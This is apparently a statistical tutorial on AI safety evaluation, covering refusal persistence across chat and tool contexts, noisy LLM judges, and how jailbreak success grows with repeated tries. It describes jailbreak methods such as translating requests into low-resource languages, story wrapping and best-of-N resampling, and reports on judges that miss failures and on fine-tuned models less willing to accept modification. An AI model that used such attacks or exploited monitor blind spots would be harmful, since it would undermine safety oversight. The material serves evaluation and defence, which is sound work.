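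Suppose a model always refuses 90% of requests and answers each of the other 10% half the time. In chat, it refuses 285 of 300 requests on average: the 270 it always refuses and 15 of the other 30. If the researchers send those 285 to chat again, the model answers about half of the 15, or 2.6% of the 285. It seems to have stopped refusing these requests, although nothing has changed. If the researchers also resend the 15 requests that the model answered the first time, it refuses about half of them, so the overall failure rate stays at 5%.

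The false loss is *W* / (1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average failure rate. It depends on how the failures are distributed across requests. With an average failure rate of 5%, the false loss would be zero if 5% of requests always failed and the rest never did, and 5% if every request failed 5% of the time. It always lies between zero and the average failure rate, but a single response to each request doesn't show where.

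The effect could be large in Gupta and colleagues' conditional rates. They count only requests refused in chat, which doesn't remove the lucky refusals, although they argue that it keeps the model's ordinary refusal rate from affecting the measure. Llama-3.1-70B failed to refuse 24% of the harmful requests in chat, so asking again in chat could have produced an apparent loss of up to 24%. The measured loss in the tool session was 23%. Of the five models, only Qwen3-14B had a measured loss (52%) above its ceiling (25%). This check is rough because failing to refuse and taking a forbidden action are different events, and the real effect of chance may have been much smaller than the ceiling.

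The remedy is a null run, which repeats the test in the original context. In the invented study, the researchers would send all 300 requests to chat twice and to the tool session once. They could then take the requests refused in the first chat run and use McNemar's test to compare failures in the second chat run with failures in the tool session. Neither of these outcomes was used to select the requests, so requests refused by chance in the first run affect both equally. This tests whether the tool session adds failures among requests that chat testing had passed. If the researchers only want to know which context has more failures overall, they don't need to select requests.

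Repeated runs of unchanged models show why null runs are worth doing. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once in five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal labels changed between runs that always chose the most probable token. Most of these changes cancelled out, because some labels changed from refusal to compliance and others changed the other way. They would not have cancelled out in a sample of requests selected because the model had refused them once.

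The overall rate usually changes less than the individual labels. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied models built from many small subnetworks, called experts. Operators can speed up these models by running fewer experts at a time. In 84 comparisons between repeated runs of the original models on 472 harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers never changed by more than 2.75 percentage points. Running about two-thirds of the usual experts raised one model's rate under a jailbreak by 18.4 points, from 46.6% to 65.0%. That increase is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, but a 2-point increase would have been within it.

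These 2.75 points don't apply to a model that fails 1% of the time, because rates near zero vary less. Each study needs null runs with its own model and requests. A single null run of 300 requests is about as noisy as the comparison it is meant to check, so it helps to have several.

### Showing that refusals persist

If five requests fail only in the tool session and none fail only in chat, the p-value is 0.063. This doesn't show that the refusals persisted, because a non-significant result can mean that the contexts are alike or that the study was too small to tell. The measured failure rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the tool session, and the share of requests that fail only there could be as high as about 3.5%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. Zhou, Yao and colleagues found that the effects of the Spanish and Chinese translations on Gemini differed by 0.0 percentage points, but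 they don't describe the effects as equivalent because the interval ran from −4.9 to 5.4.

To show persistence, researchers have to set a margin before the test, which is the largest increase in the failure rate they would consider unimportant. They then calculate an interval for the difference in failure rates. A non-inferiority test requires the upper end of the interval to be below the margin, while an equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between minus and plus the margin. Non-inferiority is usually the right question for safety, since nobody needs to rule out an improvement. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends a 95% interval for both tests, but many researchers use a 90% interval, which tests each side at 5%.

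In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three agent harnesses, using benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. The equivalence margin, registered before testing, was ±2 percentage points. Averaged over models and benchmarks, two of the harnesses lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 scored responses, this decrease was statistically significant but small enough to pass the equivalence test. The third harness, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

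Averages can hide much larger changes in individual models. On the flattery benchmark, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An equivalence result for an average therefore can't show that any particular model is safe in the new context.

A margin of 2 points is also far too wide for rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time in chat, this margin would allow the rate in the tool session to triple, and the 3-point margin used by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues would allow it to quadruple. Their margin makes more sense for their study, where the original failure rates were much higher. They used it to assess a repair that runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer. On 889 new requests, the repaired models gave harmful answers 0.6 to 2.6 points more often than the originals, and two of the three passed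 a non-inferiority test.

Narrow margins require large samples. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in both contexts, and half of the failures in each context are on requests that fail in both. To show with 80% power that the tool session adds less than 0.5 percentage points, researchers would need about 2,500 paired requests, or about 4,900 per context with separate samples. With 300 paired requests, they could meet a margin of 1 point if no request failed only in the tool session, because the upper bound on the increase would be 0.99 points. One such failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 points.

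### A calibrated test for changes after fine-tuning

Kaplan's October 2026 study combines null runs, a positive control and equivalence bounds in one experiment. It tests whether fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one subject changes its behaviour elsewhere. The unit is the question stem, a single question about a particular tendency, which another model rewrites in six ways. Thirty stems test self-interest, for instance whether the model turns down resources its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set has 35 harmful requests, which are not reworded. Kaplan pairs the answers to each question and calculates intervals by resampling whole stems.

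For the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the average signed difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, the "dose", ranged from 0% to 100%. Kaplan mainly compared the harmful versions with the 0% version, which was trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning itself can weaken refusals. Training on correct advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original model, this decrease would also have been counted as an effect of the harmful advice.

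The resolution is the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, the resolution is about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on (the model writes out intermediate steps before answering). For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, it is 6.5 to 11 points, because their answers vary more. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many stems. A better labelling model would barely help, since labelling noise accounts for only 2% to 16% of the variation.

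The table gives the change in the percentage of Qwen's answers that avoided self-interest, compared with the 0% version.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% version looks unaffected. Its 90% interval runs from −2.9 to 0.9 points, so the equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the interval, is ±2.9, well inside Kaplan's reference margin of ±5. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a drop of 30 points. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have good statistical evidence of persistence but would be wrong about any product that turns reasoning off to save time. The bound for the 25% version with reasoning off is ±9.2, so the data can't rule out a change of 5 points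 there.

The reasoning-on bound is somewhat too narrow. Kaplan measured several doses on different servers, and even the unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points between servers. Also, after the experiments, Kaplan chose the ±5 margin and calculated the bounds. Neither problem could explain a 30-point difference between the two settings. The same pattern appeared in the model's medical advice, where the 75% version gave harmful answers to 2% of new questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

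It is less clear why reasoning hides the change. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. In an exploratory test, replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to hide part of the change too, which fits the first explanation better.

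Kaplan's test is much less sensitive to changes in refusal. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest change it can reliably detect ranges from 11 to 23 percentage points. Reducing the 11-point figure to 1 point would take more than 4,000 requests if the failure rates stayed the same.

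## Counting failures when the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. In most large studies, the labels come from a judge, usually another language model that applies the rubric to each response. Judges sometimes miss real failures and sometimes flag safe responses. A judge's sensitivity, *r*, is the share of real failures it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of safe responses it flags.

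Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 0.1% of them are failures. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would on average produce these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe responses | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The flagged share is 1.09%, eleven times the true failure rate of 0.1%, and only one flag in twelve is real. Most flags are false because there are 999 safe responses for every failure. In 10,000 responses, raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one real failure to the count, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 50 false ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates what share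 of views go to forbidden content. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the flags would be false if the true rate were also 0.1%.

Agreement with human labels is a poor guide to a judge's quality here. The judge in the table gives the right label 99.0% of the time, but a judge that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms because nobody looks at responses that the judge passed. If a model produced ten failures, a judge with 20% sensitivity would miss all of them about 11% of the time, and the resulting count of zero would look the same as one from a safe model.

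### Correcting the count

If researchers know *r* and *f*, they can work backwards from the flagged share. With a true failure rate of *p*, the expected flagged share *q* has one part from failures and one from safe responses:

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true failure rate.

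It is exactly right only because the calculation used the exact false-positive rate. With the same 109 flags, small changes in the assumed rate give very different results:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.66% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 1.5% | −0.46% |

Researchers have to estimate *f* by checking the judge against human labels. If they check 1,000 safe responses and the judge flags 10, the 95% interval for *f* runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, which covers nearly the whole table. To know *f* to within 0.05 percentage points, which is half the failure rate, they would need about 150,000 human-checked safe responses, far more than the test contains.

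Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. With *n* responses labelled only by the judge, and a separate calibration set of *m*₀ safe responses and *m*₁ failures that humans have labelled too, it is

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

With 1,000 safe responses in the calibration set, the middle term makes up about 90% of the variance, and the standard error is 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the failure rate. The last term is tiny because *p*² is one in a million. The best way to divide a labelling budget would be to label about 330 safe responses for every failure. Even if *f* were known exactly, the interval would be 0.10% plus or minus 0.23 percentage points, because the number of false alarms in 10,000 responses varies by chance.

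The correction works much better when failures are common. Dobi and colleagues apply it when the false-positive rate *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Otherwise they report the raw rate. In the example, *f* is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate, so the correction is necessary, but its result is nearly useless.

#### When the judge flags nothing

If *q* is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case, from a comparison of the automatic quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders with a human reading of the transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, although the human review confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. The paper's running estimate across batches is that the check catches about 18%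 of problems. Most of the problems were service faults, such as losing track of the customer's order, and the test conversations contained more hard cases than ordinary traffic would.

The check reported far fewer problems than its language model flagged. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But its rubric had no category for most of them, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed also did not use the model's scores. It failed a conversation only for a technical breakdown or the violation of a fixed rule. Researchers therefore need to measure the sensitivity of the whole labelling process, from the transcript to the final count, by putting known failures through it.

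When the judge's sensitivity is known, a count of zero flags can still bound the failure rate. Zero flags in 300 independent trials give an upper bound of 0.99% on the flagged share. Since the flagged share is at least the sensitivity *r* times the failure rate *p*, the failure rate is at most 0.99% / *r*. This is 1.1% for a sensitivity of 90% and 5.0% for a sensitivity of 20%. In Zhang and colleagues' silent batch, the measured sensitivity was 0 out of 23, so this method gives no bound.

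Sensitivity is also uncertain. If the judge flags 18 of 20 known failures, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is 72%. Using 72% raises the bound on the failure rate to 1.4%, and the combined confidence is at least 90%, since either bound could be wrong. The known failures also have to resemble those the tested model would produce, which researchers can't check if they have never seen that model fail.

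### Certifying a model with a noisy judge

Many developers want to show that a failure rate is below a limit, α, using a few human labels and many labels from a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test estimates *r* and *f* on the human-labelled set, then converts the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged share, *f* + (*r* − *f*)α. The model passes if its flagged share is far enough below this limit to allow for chance in both sets of labels.

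Feng and colleagues' main illustration has 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. In experiments with small toxicity classifiers and with answers from Alpaca-7B, the test kept wrongful passes close to the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also passed acceptable models more often than a test using only the human labels. It always did worse than an ideal version that knew the judge's error rates exactly, a difference they call the oracle gap.

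Three worked examples from Feng and colleagues show how large the uncertainty can be with 25 human labels. The classifier and the judge were the same each time, but the estimated false-positive rate was 53% in the first sample, 16% in the second and 0% in the third. With the first sample, the test certified that the classifier's error rate was below 30%, when it was 41%. Feng and colleagues chose these samples to illustrate disagreements between methods, so such errors happen less often than the examples suggest.

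The design does not work for rare failures. With a limit of 1%, a random sample of 100 human-labelled responses would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Even if the estimates of *r* and *f* were exact, a model tested with the judge from the earlier example would pass only if the judge flagged less than 0.17% of its responses. The judge would flag about 1% of responses from a model that never failed, so even that model could not pass. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, but the judge's false alarms would be a serious problem even with an exact method.

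They also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. With *p* as the model's true failure rate and a large number of judge labels, it is

(*r* − *f*)² > [α²*r*(1 − *r*)/*p* + (1 − α)²*f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For a limit of 25% and a true rate of 20%, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.22, so the judge helps. For a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the right side is 2.3, so researchers would do better to use the human labels alone. The judge would help in this second case only if its false-positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.2%.

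A more efficient alternative is prediction-powered inference. Researchers take the judge's flagged share and subtract the judge's average error, measured on a random sample with human labels:

corrected rate = flagged share − average of (judge's label − human label)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The estimate requires the human-labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses that the judge labels. Rogan–Gladen also works with a calibration set that contains extra failures, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same on that set as on the responses being evaluated, which is one reason Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it.

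For rare failures, neither method gains much from the judge's labels. In the 0.1% example, the basic form of prediction-powered inference has about ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, because it adds the noise from all the false alarms. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight. With the best possible weight, about 0.08, and unlimited judge labels, it reduces the variance by only 7%. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo proposes that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is above 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Here the squared correlation is 0.07. It would reach 0.4 only if the false-positive rate were about 0.1%.

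### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

A judge that is too inaccurate to replace human reviewers can still save them most of the work of finding failures. In the example, reviewers who read the 109 flagged responses would find 9 of the 10 failures. If they picked responses at random instead, they would have to read about 9,000 to find as many.

For rare failures, the best procedure is therefore to use the judge as a filter. The researchers set it to be sensitive, so that it flags anything doubtful. Human reviewers then read every flagged response, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of the unflagged ones, which shows how many failures the judge missed. If *F* flagged responses are real failures, and reviewers find *k* failures in a sample of *u* from the *U* unflagged responses, then

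estimated number of failures = *F* + *k* × *U*/*u*

The weight *U*/*u* matters because each sampled response represents many that nobody read. Suppose reviewers confirm 9 of the flagged responses as failures and find one failure in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. That one failure counts as 9.9, so the estimate is 18.9 failures in 10,000 responses, or 0.19%. Adding the two counts without weights would give 10 failures, or 0.10%. Dividing the 10 failures by the 1,109 responses that people read would give 0.90%.

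If the unflagged sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the number missed:

| Unflagged responses reviewed, with no failures | Upper bound on the share missed | Upper bound on failures missed among 9,891 | Upper bound on the total failure rate, with 9 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 98 | 1.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 0.19% |

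To show that missed failures add at most ε to the failure rate, reviewers need to read about 3/ε unflagged responses and find no failures. For ε = 0.1%, that is about 3,000 responses, the same number they would need to establish a 0.1% bound without a judge. The judge therefore makes failures easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the reading needed to show that missed failures are rare.

The last column applies only to these 10,000 responses. To estimate an upper limit on the model's underlying failure rate, we also need an upper limit for the 9 confirmed failures, because another 10,000 responses would contain a different number. Splitting the 5% risk of error evenly between the two limits gives upper limits of 0.17% for failures the judge catches and 0.36% for those it misses (with 1,000 unflagged responses reviewed), or about 0.5% in total.

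#### A worked audit

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) audited a judge in nearly this way. The benchmark tests whether AI agents stay within the client's limits while doing authorised security tests. An automatic check proved a violation in 227 of 1,440 sessions, and the judge read the other 1,213 and flagged 331 of them. An expert then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names.

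Of the 50 flagged sessions the expert reviewed, 36 contained real violations. Scaled up to all 331 flags, this gives about 238 real violations and 93 false alarms. The expert found no violations in the 50 unflagged sessions reviewed, so Caldwell and colleagues put the judge's sensitivity at 100%. The 882 unflagged sessions and the 93 false alarms make about 975 sessions without a violation, and the judge left 90.5% of them unflagged. The corrected violation rate among the 1,213 sessions is 19.6%, down from 27.3% before correction.

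The sensitivity of 100% is much less certain than it looks. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged sessions is compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.8% among all 882, or about 51 missed violations. At that upper limit, the sensitivity would be about 82% and the overall violation rate about 24%. The audit also covered only 50 of the 331 flagged sessions, so the 72% share of real violations among them is an estimate too. Reading all 331 would have removed that uncertainty.

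An earlier set of 100 human-labelled sessions had given a false-positive rate of 34.6% instead of 9.5%. Most of those false alarms came from borderline sessions on which the human reviewers had also disagreed. If Caldwell and colleagues had used the earlier rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction, they would have estimated a violation rate of −11% among the 1,213 sessions. A false-positive rate measured on one set of responses can therefore be badly wrong for another.

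#### Choosing which unflagged responses to read

Researchers can use their reading time better if the judge gives a risk score instead of a yes or no. They read more of the high-scoring responses and fewer of the low-scoring ones, then weight each one they read by one divided by its probability of selection. Every response needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out failures the score misses. At Pinterest, sampling by risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

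Sampling too heavily from high risk scores can make the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulations, sampling by the fourth power of the risk score brought the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself. The few violations with low scores had such large weights that they dominated the result.

Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of 1,000 safe unflagged responses as failures, the ten errors count as 99 failures and add a percentage point to the estimated rate. At least two people should therefore confirm any failure found in the unflagged sample. Reviewers also miss failures. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements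 were real defects that one of them had missed. Combining reviews helps. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer on both policies the company tested.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Some disagreements between judges come from errors, and others from different ideas of what a failure is. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2-7B answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no trick wording. The share of requests with at least one failure depended heavily on the judge:

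| Judge | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases; any response without one counts | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the help is | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

Some of the responses that the first judge counted were incoherent, so the 100% is not evidence that the model helped with every request. Rare false alarms could explain the difference between the last two rows. If 42% of requests really produced a failure, a false-positive rate of about 0.15% per response would raise the measured share to 50%. The human figure is also rough, because one person judged the responses without a written standard.

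*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how to include the choice of judge in the margin of error. In its framework, called total evaluation error, several judges label the same responses under several wordings of the instructions. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variance in the average score comes from the items, the judges, the wordings and their combinations.

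In one application, three judges labelled 141 prompt-and-response pairs from a safety benchmark, 94% of which were safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and 16.7% came from judges disagreeing more about some items than others. The effect of instruction wording on particular judges added 12.4%. Adding items reduces only the second of these sources of variance, so even unlimited items would reduce the standard error by at most 25%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve it, but would require nine times as many labels per item.

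In the safety study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. More data can make the usual intervals worse by narrowing them around one judge's average. In a test with 2,000 pairs of chatbot answers, a nominal 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

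Messing's method measures how much judges differ, not which of them is right. Three judges that all overlook the same kind of harmful tool call would agree perfectly, and the method would report a small error. The percentages also come from a few judges and one benchmark, so researchers need to run a small pilot with their own judges.

### Whether the errors cancel in a comparison

If the judge has the same *r* and *f* in both contexts, its bias partly cancels. Subtracting the two flagged shares gives

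*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (*r* − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

The false alarms cancel out on average, and the measured difference has the right sign but is somewhat too small. Kaplan relies on this kind of cancellation when comparing fine-tuned models. In the invented study, a true difference of 2.0 percentage points would be measured as about 1.8.

False alarms add random noise that does not cancel between the two contexts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge would wrongly flag about three requests in each context, usually different ones. These would add about six false discordant pairs to the eight real ones. A split of 7 to 1 would become about 10 to 4, and the p-value would rise from 0.070 to 0.18.

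The judge's errors don't cancel when the context changes how responses look. A chat refusal is usually a short apology, whereas a tool session may contain commands, file contents and status messages, which could cause more errors from a judge tested only on chat. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in both contexts and the judge catches 90% of failures, but its false-positive rate is 1% in chat and 3% in tool sessions. The judge then flags 1.9% of chat responses and 3.9% of tool sessions. The model seems to fail about twice as often with tools, and a larger study would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

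A real effect can be hidden if the judge is more sensitive in one context than in another. Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic check was more likely to catch a problem visible in a single reply than one spread over several turns. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in chat and 3% in the tool session, but the judge catches 90% of failures in chat and only 20% in the tool session. It would correctly flag 0.9% of chat responses and 0.6% of tool-session responses, making the tool session look safer than chat.

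Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of how much the style of an answer can matter. They compared eight attacks on three models, using 50 requests for each. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the answer back. The search for refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of any attack, while Qwen3-30B gave it 2.7%, the lowest. For one model, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers were just the request translated back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

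A judge can be stricter than another on one attack and more lenient on a different one. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the trained classifier counted no successes, while Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%. For the translated requests, the classifier gave the higher figure, 62.7%. Without human labels for these answers, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is error, but the ranking of the attacks by success rate depends on the judge.

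A judge can agree well with people on average and still have such problems. In a hypothetical example from Arawjo, researchers combined several judges and checked them on separate data. The resulting judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters, yet it produced a difference between conditions that looked highly significant and was entirely false. An agreement figure pooled over all conditions can't show that the judge is too harsh in one and too lenient in another.

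Researchers therefore have to check the judge separately in each context. For rare failures, this means reviewing every flagged response and a random sample of unflagged ones in both contexts. In a paired study, it makes sense to read both responses to a request whenever the judge flags either one, because a missed failure in the other context would create a false discordant pair. The invented study has only 600 responses, so people can read them all. They will usually be able to tell the context from the tool calls in the transcript, but they don't need to see the judge's label.

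## Failure rates when the same request is tried many times

In the invented study, each request gets one response per context, but a determined user can send the same request a hundred times and needs only one harmful answer. The per-response rate, the share of all responses that are failures, doesn't show how often such a user would succeed. To measure that, researchers need the per-request rate, the share of requests with at least one failure among *N* responses. Many papers call it the attack success rate at *N*, or ASR@*N*.

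If a request fails with probability *p* on each independent response, the chance of at least one failure in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The per-request rate is the average of this chance over all requests, so it depends on how *p* varies between them. All three models in this table have a per-response rate of 1%:

| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
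| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 5% of requests fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% of requests always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average, the top row is the highest possible per-request rate and the bottom row is the lowest. Putting the average rate into the formula for a single request therefore gives the worst case rather than an estimate. Nguyen and colleagues warn against this mistake.

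Researchers who have *n* responses to each request can calculate the per-request rate for any *N* up to *n*. If *k* of the *n* responses are failures, the chance that a random selection of *N* includes at least one failure is 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *N*)/C(*n*, *N*). With 2 failures in 100 responses, for example, the chance of at least one failure in 10 tries is 19%. One response per request, as in the invented study, gives no information about any *N* above 1.

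### Ten thousand responses to each request

The increase that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, with 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, also appeared in the other three models they tested:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
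| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column comes from greedy decoding (temperature 0) and the second from sampling at temperature 1, so the columns differ in temperature as well as number of tries. A request that fails on 30% of sampled responses could still get a refusal every time under greedy decoding. Some of the increase may therefore come from the higher temperature. A fairer baseline would be the average failure rate per response across the 10,000 samples.

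False alarms by the judge also add up over so many responses. The judge is a small language model that scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 7,400, that alone would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. But such a high error rate is unlikely, because the same judge flagged at least one of Olmo's 10,000 responses for only 17.9% of the requests. Even if all those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, Llama would still need real failures on about 68% of the requests to reach 74%.

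This argument depends on the judge raising false alarms equally often on both models. Llama's safe responses may be harder to judge, for example if they discuss the topic at greater length. Human reviewers could settle the question with fairly little work, because they need to confirm only one failure per request. Missed failures matter much less here. If a request fails once in 1,000 responses and the judge catches only half of the failures, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one failure across 10,000 responses.

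The experiment used only 313 requests, despite the huge number of responses, so the 95% interval for Olmo's 17.9% on similar requests is about 14% to 23%.

Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2-7B showed a similar increase with far fewer tries. The informal human estimate was that 42% of requests failed at least once in 100 responses. When the model answered each of the 50 requests only once, none of the three judges found a failure. These results are compatible because, if every request failed 0.54% of the time, 42% would fail at least once in 100 tries, and 50 single responses would contain no failures 76% of the time.

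### Why the share of unbroken requests falls so slowly

To predict the per-request rate for more tries than they have run, researchers have to assume something about how *p* varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta-binomial model, this time with a separate failure probability for each request instead of each family. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to

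*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1)

The average rate is α/(α + β). If α is well below 1 and β is large, most requests have a rate very close to zero and a few have a much higher one.

Now take the requests that have produced *j* safe responses in a row. Requests with a high *p* are less likely to get this far, which multiplies the density by (1 − *p*)^*j*. The result is another beta distribution, with β + *j* in place of β. The chance that the next response is a failure is its average:

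*h*(*j*) = α / (α + β + *j*)

This is the discrete-time hazard again, counted in tries instead of turns. Multiplying the chances of no failure at each try gives the share of requests that have not yet failed after *N* tries:

[β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *N* − 1) / (α + β + *N* − 1)]

For large *j*, the hazard is close to α/*j*. Adding these up to *N* gives about α ln *N*, so the product shrinks in proportion to e^(−α ln *N*), which is *N*^(−α). In full, the scaling law is

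share not yet failed ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average rate is 1%, as in the first table. The model predicts a per-request rate of 22% after 100 tries, 37% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000.

A decline of this form is called a power law. It is much slower than the exponential decline in each single request's chance of having no failure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. As the tries go on, the requests that have not yet failed are increasingly the ones that almost never fail, which slows the average decline. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the density of *p* near zero is a power of *p*. One of the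 models they examined, Llama 3 8B, failed on every request within the number of tries allowed. It had no such group of very resistant requests, and its per-request rate rose faster than a power law.

The prediction therefore depends mostly on the requests that fail least often, which are the hardest to measure. With 100 responses per request, researchers can't tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, since both usually produce no failures.

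### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues estimate α from the number of failures for each request in *n* tries. They then extrapolate from the share of requests that had no failure in those *n* tries:

predicted share not failed after *N* = measured share not failed after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α

If 40% of requests have not failed after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the predicted share that still have not failed after 1,000 tries is 0.40 × 0.1^0.3 = 20%. The predicted per-request failure rate is therefore 80%.

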